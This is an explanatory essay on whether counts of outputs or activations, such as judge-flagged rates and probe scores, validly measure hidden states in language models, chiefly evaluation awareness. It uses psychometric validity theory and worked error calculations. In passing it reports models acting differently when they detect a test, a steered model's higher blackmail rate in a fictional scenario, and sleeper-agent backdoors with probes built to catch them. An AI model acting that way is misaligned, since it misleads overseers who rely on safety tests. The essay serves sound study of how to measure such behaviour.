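# Can counts of behaviour or activations measure a language model's internal state?

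## What is a language model's internal state, and what is counted in its place?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. While a model processes a prompt, its computations can carry information that never appears in its answer, such as that the prompt looks like a safety test or that the user is in danger. An *internal state* is a condition of this kind, carried by the numbers inside the model while it works. Nobody can observe such a state directly, so researchers use a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for it and is very often a count.

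People make decisions based on these counts. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that developers now report, in the documents they publish with new frontier models, how often each model writes that it is being tested. The figure is meant to show *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. This matters because a safety test reveals little about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, point to welfare assessments in which developers ask a model to rate its own sentiment on a numeric scale. In both cases, people treat a number as information about a model's internal state, so it helps to know what that state consists of.

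### From text to activations

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of numbers) in a table learned during training (*Curved Inference*, 2025). This vector is the token's embedding. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". If each word is one token, the model starts with four vectors.

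Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats as a shared channel: every component reads from it and adds its own result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector h after layer ℓ is

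h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "in" can include what the model has computed about "New" and "Orleans". The feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software produces a whole reply by repeatedly picking a likely token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

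The intermediate numbers a model computes are its *activations*. A 60-layer model produces 30,000 residual stream vectors for a 500-token reply, each with thousands of entries. Researchers with access to the model can read every entry exactly and still not know what any of them represents. Training adjusts the model to make the correct next token more probable, but it doesn't reserve an entry for "this is a test" or label the entries afterwards. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations as opaque to human readers for this reason.

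One way around this opacity is a *probe*, a simple function, usually a direction in activation space, that scores activations for some property. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with an imaginary model whose activation vectors have only two entries, so each can be drawn as a dot on a page. We can plot many true statements as blue dots and many false ones as red dots. If the colours separate along some direction, a dot's position along it is a score for truth, or at least for something correlated with truth.

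Real probes do this in thousands of dimensions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They took the residual stream vector at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluator vector from the user vector in each pair, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length one. To score a new prompt, they multiply its last-token vector by this direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. Because the direction points from evaluator to user, a low score marks a test-like prompt.

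Researchers usually report how well a probe separates two groups as its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, four test prompts and five ordinary prompts make 20 pairs, and if the probe scores the test prompt higher in 15 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Counting the tokens that "pass" a probe requires a cut-off score, but calculating AUROC does not.

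### Three meanings of "internal state"

If a probe separates tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.9, the activations contain *decodable information*, which an outsider can use to tell the two apart. This does not show that the model itself uses the information. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information in one brain area that never reaches another plays no part in producing behaviour, however easily a scientist could decode it. A language model's later layers may also not use a difference that a probe finds in an earlier one.

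A *functional state* changes what the model does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), paraphrasing work by Harding, requires more than a correlation between activations and a property before it grants that the model represents the property. The model must also use the information, so that removing it through an intervention would make performance on the relevant task worse. (A further criterion concerns misrepresentation. The activations must be capable of getting the property wrong, much as an object that merely resembles a face might set off the brain's response to faces.)

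Experimenters can also add a vector to the activations during processing and see how the output changes, which is called *steering*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the activations on those stories. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that steering with the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, while the "calm" vector made blackmail less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues use *functional emotions* to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion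 and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts.

When most people say that someone *believes* a thing or *feels* a certain way, they don't just mean that a concept is active. A belief is an attitude to a proposition, which is something true or false, and active concepts don't show which proposition a system represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) observes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents *Kill humans* and in one that represents *Don't kill humans*. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we still wouldn't know the system's attitude to it, since the system might take it to be true, aim at it or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Similarly, a model that summarises a news story about school exams presumably has test-related activations without representing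 its own situation as a test.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that beliefs are correct only if they are true, a standard that not every representational state shares. Herrmann and Levinstein propose requirements that a candidate for belief can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Its readings should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across logically related sentences and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing output. An earlier team's probes for truth did well on simple statements, with accuracy above 80% on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences, which would not count as the model's belief.

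Feelings are even further removed from what is counted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "sentience" only for experience with a pleasant or unpleasant quality, and holds that functional capacities can in principle exist without it. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience. Their steering results give no reason to conclude otherwise, since people can accept that a "desperate" vector raises the rate of blackmail whether or not they think machines can feel.

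From here on, "internal state" covers only decodable information and functional states. Evidence for either does not settle whether a model believes or feels anything. Ordinary verbs can still be used, as Chalmers shows with a thermostat: one can say that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without granting it a mind. "The model recognises a test" can be read in the same way. Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from stored ones, which it would encode in its weights (the parameters that training sets). During a conversation about gardening, a model's weights still store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but that fact need not be part of the model's internal state at the time.

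### What researchers count

Some counts use only what the model writes. To measure evaluation awareness, developers usually give the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes before its answer) to a *judge*, a second language model that labels or scores outputs. If the judge finds an explicit remark about being tested in 40 of 1,000 traces, the rate is 4%. To measure reasoning effort, a researcher might count words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", and conclude that a trace with twelve of them reflects more effort than a trace of equal length with three.

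Researchers can get self-ratings by asking the model directly. Martorell and Bianchi interrupted conversations with the question "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, instead of having it pick one. A model that puts 50% on 6, 30% on 7 and 20% on 8 rates itself 6.7. Ratings like this become a count only when someone reports, for example, the share above 5.

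Researchers also count activity inside the model. Its feed-forward parts contain units called neurons, and one measure is how many neurons have an output above zero on a given token. Many researchers prefer to count the units of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of items and rewrites activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each item is called a *feature*, and it fires when its weight in the sum is above zero. If 60 features fire on the last token of one prompt and 90 on the last token of another, a researcher might conclude that the model represents more about the second prompt.

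A probe's output can be counted once someone sets a threshold. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, highlighted the tokens on which an emotion vector's activation exceeded the 90th percentile for their dataset. They did this to display passages, but the share of highlighted tokens in a reply would be an obvious measure of how "desperate" the reply is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained an *activation verbaliser*, a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary prose, and had a grader check each description for references to a test.

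### The common form of a count

All these counts fit one formula:

C = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) > t]

The items x₁ to xₙ are what the researcher examines, such as responses, tokens or features. The detector g gives each item a score, and t is the threshold. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not, so C is the share of items that score above the threshold. Without the factor 1/n, C is the number of those items. The result is a single number, such as 0.3, and you cannot tell from it which items the researcher sampled, which detector they used, where they put the threshold or how they combined the 0s and 1s.

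An invented example shows how much can depend on them. A probe for evaluation awareness, with high scores for test-like text, scores two responses of ten tokens each:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Response B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

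With t = 0.5, six tokens of A qualify and three of B, so C is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. With t = 0.8, C drops to 0 for A and stays at 0.3 for B, so B now has more "awareness" than A, although the activations have not changed. Averaging the raw scores requires no threshold and gives 0.49 for A and 0.38 for B. A rule that flags a response if any token exceeds 0.8 flags only B. A researcher who samples only the last three tokens finds no qualifying tokens in B at either threshold.

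Published rates also depend on the threshold chosen. Heidari and colleagues had a judge score answers from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation) at several stages in the training of Olmo3-32B, an open model. If scores of 1 or more count, the rate rises from 0.90% in the base model to 3.37% after supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training on example answers. If only scores of 2 or more count, it falls from 0.53% to 0.07%. The fall rests on few cases, about 16 of 3,000 answers before fine-tuning and 2 of 3,000 after. But the rise consists almost entirely of answers that the judge scored as "weak or ambiguous", so neither threshold is obviously right.

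The choice of detector can matter even more. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B verbalised evaluation awareness on BBH, a benchmark of reasoning problems. The rate was 1.5% when the judge looked for remarks that someone intended to evaluate the model, and 44.5% when it looked for remarks that the prompt resembled a test question. Someone could reasonably report either figure as the rate of "evaluation awareness".

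Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens to describe from each transcript and marked the transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, a rule they call arbitrary. This rule magnifies small error rates. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently, would flag about 40% of transcripts. Theirs evidently errs less often, since it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. Sampling can also miss awareness. On one scenario the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own text did, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom included any from the short passage where the model mentioned a test. That may not be the whole explanation, because the descriptions of tokens right beside the passage didn't mention a test either.

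Researchers cannot learn from the formula which of these choices makes C follow the state. They need *ground truth*, knowledge of the state from a source independent of the proxy. One way they try to get it is by building a *model organism*, a model they train to have a known property so that they can test measuring tools on it. Donnelly and colleagues trained one to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether probes and other tools, built without information about what the sign meant, could predict from the activations when the sign would appear.

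## What would make a count a valid measure of a hidden state?

Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Instead, they give people tests and add up the answers. A test is *valid* if it measures what its users take it to measure, and *reliable* if it gives the same result when incidental choices change, such as the day of the test or the person who marks it. A broken bathroom scale that shows 70 kg whoever stands on it is reliable but not a valid measure of weight. Psychologists still disagree about what makes a test valid, and each view requires different evidence that a count is valid.

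### Measures without a criterion

Until about 1950, psychologists validated predictive tests by correlating them with a *criterion*, an outcome they cared about (*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*). For example, they might check a questionnaire about vocational interests against people's suitability for a job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed the harder case in which no criterion is fully adequate. They called an attribute that a test supposedly reflects a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which the test captures it.

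When a probe for evaluation awareness disagrees with a judge that reads the model's reasoning, the disagreement doesn't show that the probe is wrong, because the judge's label is only another proxy. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example, in which a psychologist treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this sign against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, and the psychiatrist finds him easygoing but still rates him as rigid because he leaned over to straighten a blotter on the desk. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the test isn't necessarily wrong about this patient.

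Cronbach and Meehl instead ask whether a test behaves as a theory of the construct predicts. They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher on average than "normal" people. X also has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which would be surprising if it measured ambition. They call the laws that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs a *nomological network*.

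We can sketch a small network of predictions about evaluation awareness. A count of test-aware responses should be higher on famous benchmark questions than on requests from real users. It should rise when a researcher tells the model it is being tested, fall when the researcher removes clues from the prompt, and stay about the same when someone translates the prompt into French. If one of these predictions fails, either the count or the theory is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

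A very close match can also be a reason to doubt a measure. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Similarly, models presumably miss some tests and mistake some ordinary requests for tests, so if a count separates test prompts from ordinary ones perfectly, the detector may be responding to how the prompts are written rather than to anything the model has worked out about them.

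People also have to agree on what a construct means before they can agree on the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for physical assault and another who includes repressed hostility. A result that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. Donnelly and colleagues' rates of 1.5% and 44.5% for one model differ for a similar reason, so which rate someone should accept depends on what they mean by evaluation awareness.

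A new measure can still become better than the ones it was first checked against. People first checked thermometers against their own sense of warmth. But thermometers gave more regular results (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists later explained why heat makes mercury expand. We now trust a thermometer over a hand when the two disagree. A probe that researchers first check against a model's remarks about being tested could likewise become more trustworthy than those remarks, if it helps researchers find regularities in other observations and explain them.

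Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and try to put bounds on it. If a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then 0.60² = 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. So between 36% and 84% of the reliable variation reflects creativity, a wide range but more informative than the label "validated". Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists do this, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

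### Agreement between different methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by very similar methods, and validity is agreement when the methods are very different. If a judge labels the same 1,000 responses twice and the labels match, that is evidence of reliability. If a judge that reads the text and a probe that reads activations flag the same responses, that is *convergent* evidence of validity.

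Researchers also need *discriminant* evidence, meaning low correlations with measures of other attributes, because two measures can agree on the wrong thing. Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring several attributes by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of one attribute should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of a different attribute, even one that uses the same method. The pattern of correlations among the attributes should also be similar across methods.

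Campbell and Fiske's examples include a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst in two ways, with an obstruction box (the animal has to cross a barrier to reach what it wants) and by how much the animal ran in an activity wheel. The two measures of hunger correlated 0.48, and the two measures of thirst only 0.33. But hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with the wheel, about as strongly as each wheel measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Evidently the wheel scores depended mostly on something the wheel brought out in each animal, such as a general tendency to run, and much less on the drive they were meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske call this *method variance*.

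Researchers who study language models seldom have a full table of this kind, but even a small one would be useful. Suppose a probe for evaluation awareness has a correlation of 0.8 with a probe for task difficulty, but only 0.3 with a judge's labels for evaluation awareness. Both probes probably respond to the same thing, such as long or formal prompts. A researcher who had computed only the second correlation might have reported it as modest support for the awareness probe.

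### Does the state have to cause the count?

All the evidence so far consists of correlations and predictions. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. This definition mentions neither correlation nor prediction. A bathroom scale's readings would correlate well with height, because tall people tend to be heavy, but the scale wouldn't be measuring height.

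If every test prompt in a dataset is a multiple-choice question and no ordinary prompt is, a probe that responds only to lettered answer options will correlate strongly with a language model's evaluation awareness in that dataset. But if a researcher tells the model in the middle of an ordinary chat that it is being tested, the model's awareness may change while the probe's score stays the same. The probe is therefore not valid on this definition, even though it correlates strongly with awareness in the dataset.

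Cronbach and Meehl would probably reach the same verdict on that probe, because its score doesn't change when their theory predicts it should. The two views differ on whether the attribute has to exist. *Primacy of theory?* contrasts Borsboom and colleagues' realism with a positivist reading of Cronbach and Meehl, on which a test is valid when the observed relations between scores match the theoretical relations between constructs. This reading doesn't require any claim that the construct refers to something real. A realist treats the same match only as evidence of validity. Suppose a model has one state that responds to exam-like formatting and an unrelated one that responds to signs of being watched, and a count mixes the two. The count could satisfy a loose network of predictions for "evaluation awareness" even though the model has no single state of that description.

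I think the realist definition is better for this question, because people who report these counts usually mean to describe a condition inside the model. But it only specifies what has to be true, so researchers still need the kinds of evidence that Cronbach, Meehl, Campbell and Fiske asked for to find out whether it is. It also helps to evaluate the test separately from the theory that the construct belongs to, as *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends for psychology. The definition requires the state to affect the count, but leaves open whether the state also changes the model's behaviour.

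### The case for prediction alone

Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks wants the score to predict good work, and doesn't care about skill with blocks for its own sake. Some psychologists went further and held that a test can only predict. Cronbach and Meehl quote one of them, Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion.

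This view is attractive for AI developers because they can use a count without a theory of what the model represents. Suppose a developer wants to know how much worse a model will behave with customers than it did in safety tests. Suppose also that a count of test-aware remarks predicted this gap well across 40 earlier models, including models that weren't used to choose the count. The developer can then decide how much extra monitoring a new model needs, estimate how often that decision will be wrong and check the forecast after release. The realist's demand, by contrast, may be impossible to meet with certainty. Even Cronbach and Meehl accept that a construct can be adopted but never proved correct.

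A milder position also ties validity to use. *The argument-based approach to validity* (2026) applies the approach of the psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane to measurement in health. Investigators first state what they want to measure, the context of use and how they propose to interpret the scores, then evaluate the inferences from the scores. On this approach, a count can support one claim but not another. If a judge flags 4% of a model's traces, the figure might justify the claim that the model mentions tests more often than its predecessor did on the same prompts, but not the claim that it failed to recognise a test in the other 96%.

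A count that has predicted behaviour may stop doing so when conditions change. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured the correlation, and then needs some idea of what the test measures. AI developers are regularly in that position, because each new model is trained differently. Cronbach and Meehl also argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their performance at school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training a model until it stops writing about tests is much like coaching it. The count falls, but the state may be unchanged, and the developer can't tell whether it is from the correlation in the 40 earlier models.

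A count that predicts an outcome is enough for a developer who keeps measuring that outcome under similar conditions. But it doesn't show that the model has stopped recognising tests.

### Five questions about a count

These theories suggest five questions, and a count can do well on some of them and badly on others.

*Is it reliable?* Researchers can check by running the judge again, drawing a different sample of tokens or rewording the grading instructions. If the count changes a lot, it can't track any state closely. But high reliability is only weak evidence that a count is valid, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that making a test's items agree very closely can lower its validity. For example, if ten grading questions all ask whether the model wrote the word "test", their answers will agree, but a model that writes "this customer doesn't seem real" won't be counted.

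One way to check a count is to vary the hidden state by degrees, for example by writing four versions of a prompt with zero, one, two and three clues that it is a test. A valid count should rise from each version to the next, at least on average.

The count should be specific to the hidden state, so it shouldn't change when researchers vary something else, such as task difficulty or prompt length. If a count of the word "wait" rises with effort, with doubt and with a chatty writing style, researchers can't treat it as a measure of any one of them.

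*Is the count calibrated in absolute terms?* If 6% of responses are flagged, the state should be present in 6% of all responses. A count may rank prompts correctly and still get this percentage wrong, like a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too low.

*Is it invariant across the things compared?* Measurement invariance means that the count relates to the state in the same way for every model, prompt or training stage in the comparison. Two people who weigh themselves on the same faulty scale can still find out who is heavier. If each uses a different faulty scale, they can't. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found a failure of this kind in probes for evaluation awareness. With the task text held fixed, different wordings of the prompts that went into building the probe put the same models in different orders. (Generalizability theory offers a way to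 work out how much of the variation in a score comes from each such choice.)

### How detector errors change a rate

When the count is a rate, we can calculate exactly how much a failure of calibration or invariance distorts it. Let π be the *prevalence*, the share of responses in which the state is present. The detector's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of those responses that it flags. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of the remaining responses that it does not flag.

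Flags come from two places. Out of all responses, a share Se × π have the state and receive a flag. A share 1 − π don't have the state, and the detector wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of these. The observed rate p is the sum:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Now take two models, A and B, which both recognise a test in 10% of their responses. The detector has a specificity of 0.99 for both. Model A usually writes down what it has noticed, so the sensitivity for A is 0.6, while B is more reticent and the sensitivity is 0.3. The observed rates are

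A: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.069

B: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.039

The two models recognise tests equally often, although A's observed rate of 6.9% is nearly twice B's 3.9%. Observed rates can even rank the models in the wrong order. If B recognised tests in 15% of its responses, its observed rate would be about 5.4%, still below A's 6.9%.

We can solve the equation for π to recover the true prevalence:

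π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists, who have the same problem with imperfect tests for diseases, know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction. For A it gives 0.059/0.59 = 10%, and for B 0.029/0.29 = 10%. But this works only because we put in the right sensitivity for each model. A researcher who had measured sensitivity on A and assumed the same value for B would put B's prevalence at 4.9%. The researcher might instead use the average, 0.45, for both, which makes A's estimate too high and B's too low:

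| Per 1,000 responses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the state | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 30 |
| False flags | 9 | 9 |
| Observed rate | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with sensitivity 0.6 for both | 10% | 4.9% |
| Corrected with sensitivity 0.45 for both | 13.4% | 6.6% |

The equation also shows when an uncorrected comparison is safe. If two models have the same sensitivity and the same specificity, subtracting one equation from the other gives

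p₁ − p₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (π₁ − π₂)

If the detector is better than chance, the factor Se + Sp − 1 lies between 0 and 1, so the observed difference has the right sign but is too small unless the detector is perfect. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, prevalences of 10% and 20% become observed rates of 6.9% and 12.8%. A researcher who only wants to know which model recognises tests more often therefore needs invariance but not calibration.

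Specificity matters most when the state is rare. If a judge's specificity is 99%, a model that never recognises a test will still have an observed rate of about 1%. Heidari and colleagues reported weak or stronger signs of awareness in 0.90% of answers before fine-tuning and 3.37% after it. A judge with a specificity of 99.1% on the first set of answers and 96.6% on the second would produce roughly these rates even if no answer showed any awareness. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but ruling it out would require measuring the judge's specificity at both stages.

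The correction makes the estimate less precise even when both error rates are known. Dividing by 0.29 multiplies the sampling error in B's rate by about 3.4, so 1,000 responses give an estimate of 10% with a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way, compared with under 3 points for A. If the detector's real specificity for B is 0.98 instead of 0.99, the observed rate becomes 4.8% and the corrected prevalence comes out at 13% instead of 10%. As the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero, and at 1 the detector's flags carry no information about the hidden state.

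### Why longer responses collect more flags

A rule that flags a response if any of its tokens qualifies magnifies small error rates more in longer responses. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a token with probability ε, independently of the other tokens. It leaves one token alone with probability 1 − ε and all n tokens alone with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

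1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, a response of 50 tokens has a 4.9% chance of getting a false flag, a response of 500 tokens about 39%, and a response of 5,000 tokens over 99%. Two models that never recognise a test could therefore have rates of 5% and 39% only because one writes ten times as much. To keep false flags at 5% in responses of 500 tokens, the researcher would need a detector that errs on about one token in 10,000.

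Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a phrase that misleads a detector at one token will often mislead it at the next. This clustering lowers the false-flag rate for whole responses. If the detector erred on either every token of a response or none, the rate would be 0.1% at any length. Researchers can measure how their own detector's false-flag rate changes with length by running it on responses of different lengths that they have good reason to think lack the state.

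Examining a fixed number of tokens per response, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with samples of 50, stops false flags from accumulating with length but makes sensitivity depend on length. Suppose a model mentions a test in one 20-token passage and the detector flags every token in it. A random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one from the passage about 88% of the time in a 500-token response, but only about 18% of the time in a 5,000-token response. Reporting the share of flagged tokens has a similar drawback, because the same passage makes up 4% of the shorter response and 0.4% of the longer one. Whichever rule researchers choose, they need to compare responses of similar length or measure the detector's error rates separately for short and long ones.

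## Where can ground truth come from when the state cannot be observed?

To measure a detector's sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to know which responses the model gave while in the state. They can't observe the state, so they infer it from what they know about the setup, such as what the prompt implies or what they trained the model to do, and each inference depends on an assumption.

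| Source of ground truth | What the researcher knows | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| State implied by the input | The correct answer, worked out from the text | The model works it out too |
| State set by instruction | What the prompt told the model | The model accepts it and isn't just playing along |
| Behaviour planted by training | What the model does, and when | The intended state comes with the behaviour |
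| Vector injected into activations | Which vector went in, where and how strongly | The result resembles the state when it occurs naturally |
| Artificial data | Every feature behind every data point | Real activations have the same structure |
| Edited prompts | How much each edit changed the behaviour | The edit changed only one relevant thing |
| Known groups | Which group should have more of the state | The groups don't differ in anything else the measure responds to |

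### Working out the state from the input

An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, used the rules of a login page. A user can always read, but can write only after logging in. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the number of failures to zero. The session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with no failures, logged out with one, logged out with two, or "rule broken", which begins with the first illegal action and never ends. The experimenter ran about 4,000 invented transcripts through the model, none of which name the state. The third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures to tell that the account is locked.

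A probe trained to predict the state from the model's activations after each event was right 88.6% of the time on sessions it hadn't seen. Always guessing the most common state would have scored 20%, and a classifier that used only the words of the transcript scored 76.9%. The probe's higher score means that the model had already partly computed the state from the transcript. The activations needn't contain any information missing from the text, since a short program that applied the rules to the transcript would be right every time.

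A harder comparison used only the positions where the order of events decides the state. For example, logging in and then out leaves a different state from logging out and then in. No method that ignores order can score above 60.4% at these positions, and the probe scored 80.8%. The same procedure did much worse on an untrained copy of the network. The experimenter also trained probes on meaningless labels that depended only on phrasing, and found that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. The later analyses therefore used layer 18, although layer 4 had the highest accuracy.

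The probe identified "logged in" and "zero failures" about 96% of the time but "two failures" only 70% of the time, usually mistaking it for "locked" when it was wrong. At the positions where order matters, its accuracy at telling these last two states apart was 50.8%, about chance. No layer did meaningfully better, and stating the rules in the prompt raised accuracy only to 56%.

The results support only the claim that this kind of probe couldn't find the count at those positions, not the experimenter's conclusion that the model doesn't store it. At other positions, right after a failed attempt, the probe correctly identified 82% of "two failures" cases and 59% of "locked" ones. These figures add up to 141%. A probe with no relevant information could not reach a total above 100%, because it would output "locked" equally often in both cases. The probe may have detected the count there, or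 something correlated with it, such as the length of the session.

Accuracy on "two failures" then fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe answered "locked". Accuracy on "locked" rose as high as 96%. The experimenter took this to mean that the model becomes more certain that the account is locked, but the probe may have learned to answer "locked" after a long uneventful stretch, whatever the model represents. Such stretches may have been more common in locked sessions, because a locked account stays locked while a session with two failures changes state at the next login attempt. Training the probe on sessions with equally long stretches in both states would test this.

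### Is the model wrong, or the probe?

When the probe outputs "locked" but the correct state is "two failures", the model may have miscounted and represent the account as locked, or it may represent neither state, which would make the probe's output a guess. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since it was 79% to 93% for these mistakes.

The experimenter used a *split-half check* to tell the explanations apart. They trained two new probes on separate halves of the training transcripts and compared their answers at the positions where the original probe had been wrong. If the model represented a wrong state there, both probes should give the same wrong answer. They agreed in only 34% of cases, and even the pair of states with the highest agreement reached only 62%. The experimenter concluded that the errors came from the probe, not from wrong states represented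 in the model.

Two probes that guess at random between two states agree half the time, and two that guess evenly among six agree about 17% of the time. So 34% is low enough to make a single, clearly encoded wrong state unlikely at most of these positions. But the low agreement could also come from a shortage of data. Each new probe had only half the data, and probes with too little data disagree because each fits chance patterns in its own half. The model might also encode a wrong state too weakly for either probe to find it reliably. Repeating the check with more transcripts would help, because agreement should rise if the shortage of data was the cause. It would also help to know how often the two probes agreed where the original probe was right.

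High agreement between the two probes wouldn't have proved that the model was mistaken, either. If long uneventful stretches occur mainly in locked sessions in both halves of the data, both probes will learn to answer "locked" after such a stretch. They will then make the same errors because of a cue in the text. Random guessing wouldn't produce the steady drift towards "locked", which suggests that some errors did have a common cause of this kind.

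The model's behaviour would be better evidence. Another login attempt is allowed after two failures but breaks a rule once the account is locked, so the model's next action could show whether it treats the account as locked. The experimenter planned to tempt the model with a task that required writing, but never ran the test.

### States that researchers create

Researchers can also try to put a model into a known state. The easiest way is to tell it something, such as that it is being tested. Training gives more control. Donnelly and colleagues' model writes § when it recognises a test, and other researchers have trained models to add type hints (optional annotations) to their code only during tests. In both cases, the researcher can see exactly when the behaviour occurs, but this doesn't establish that the model is in the intended state at the time.

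In 2024 Anthropic described probes for "sleeper agents", which are models trained to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, when a trigger appears. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of text in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes worked well across several models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour, but the researchers left open whether similar probes would detect deception that nobody had planted.

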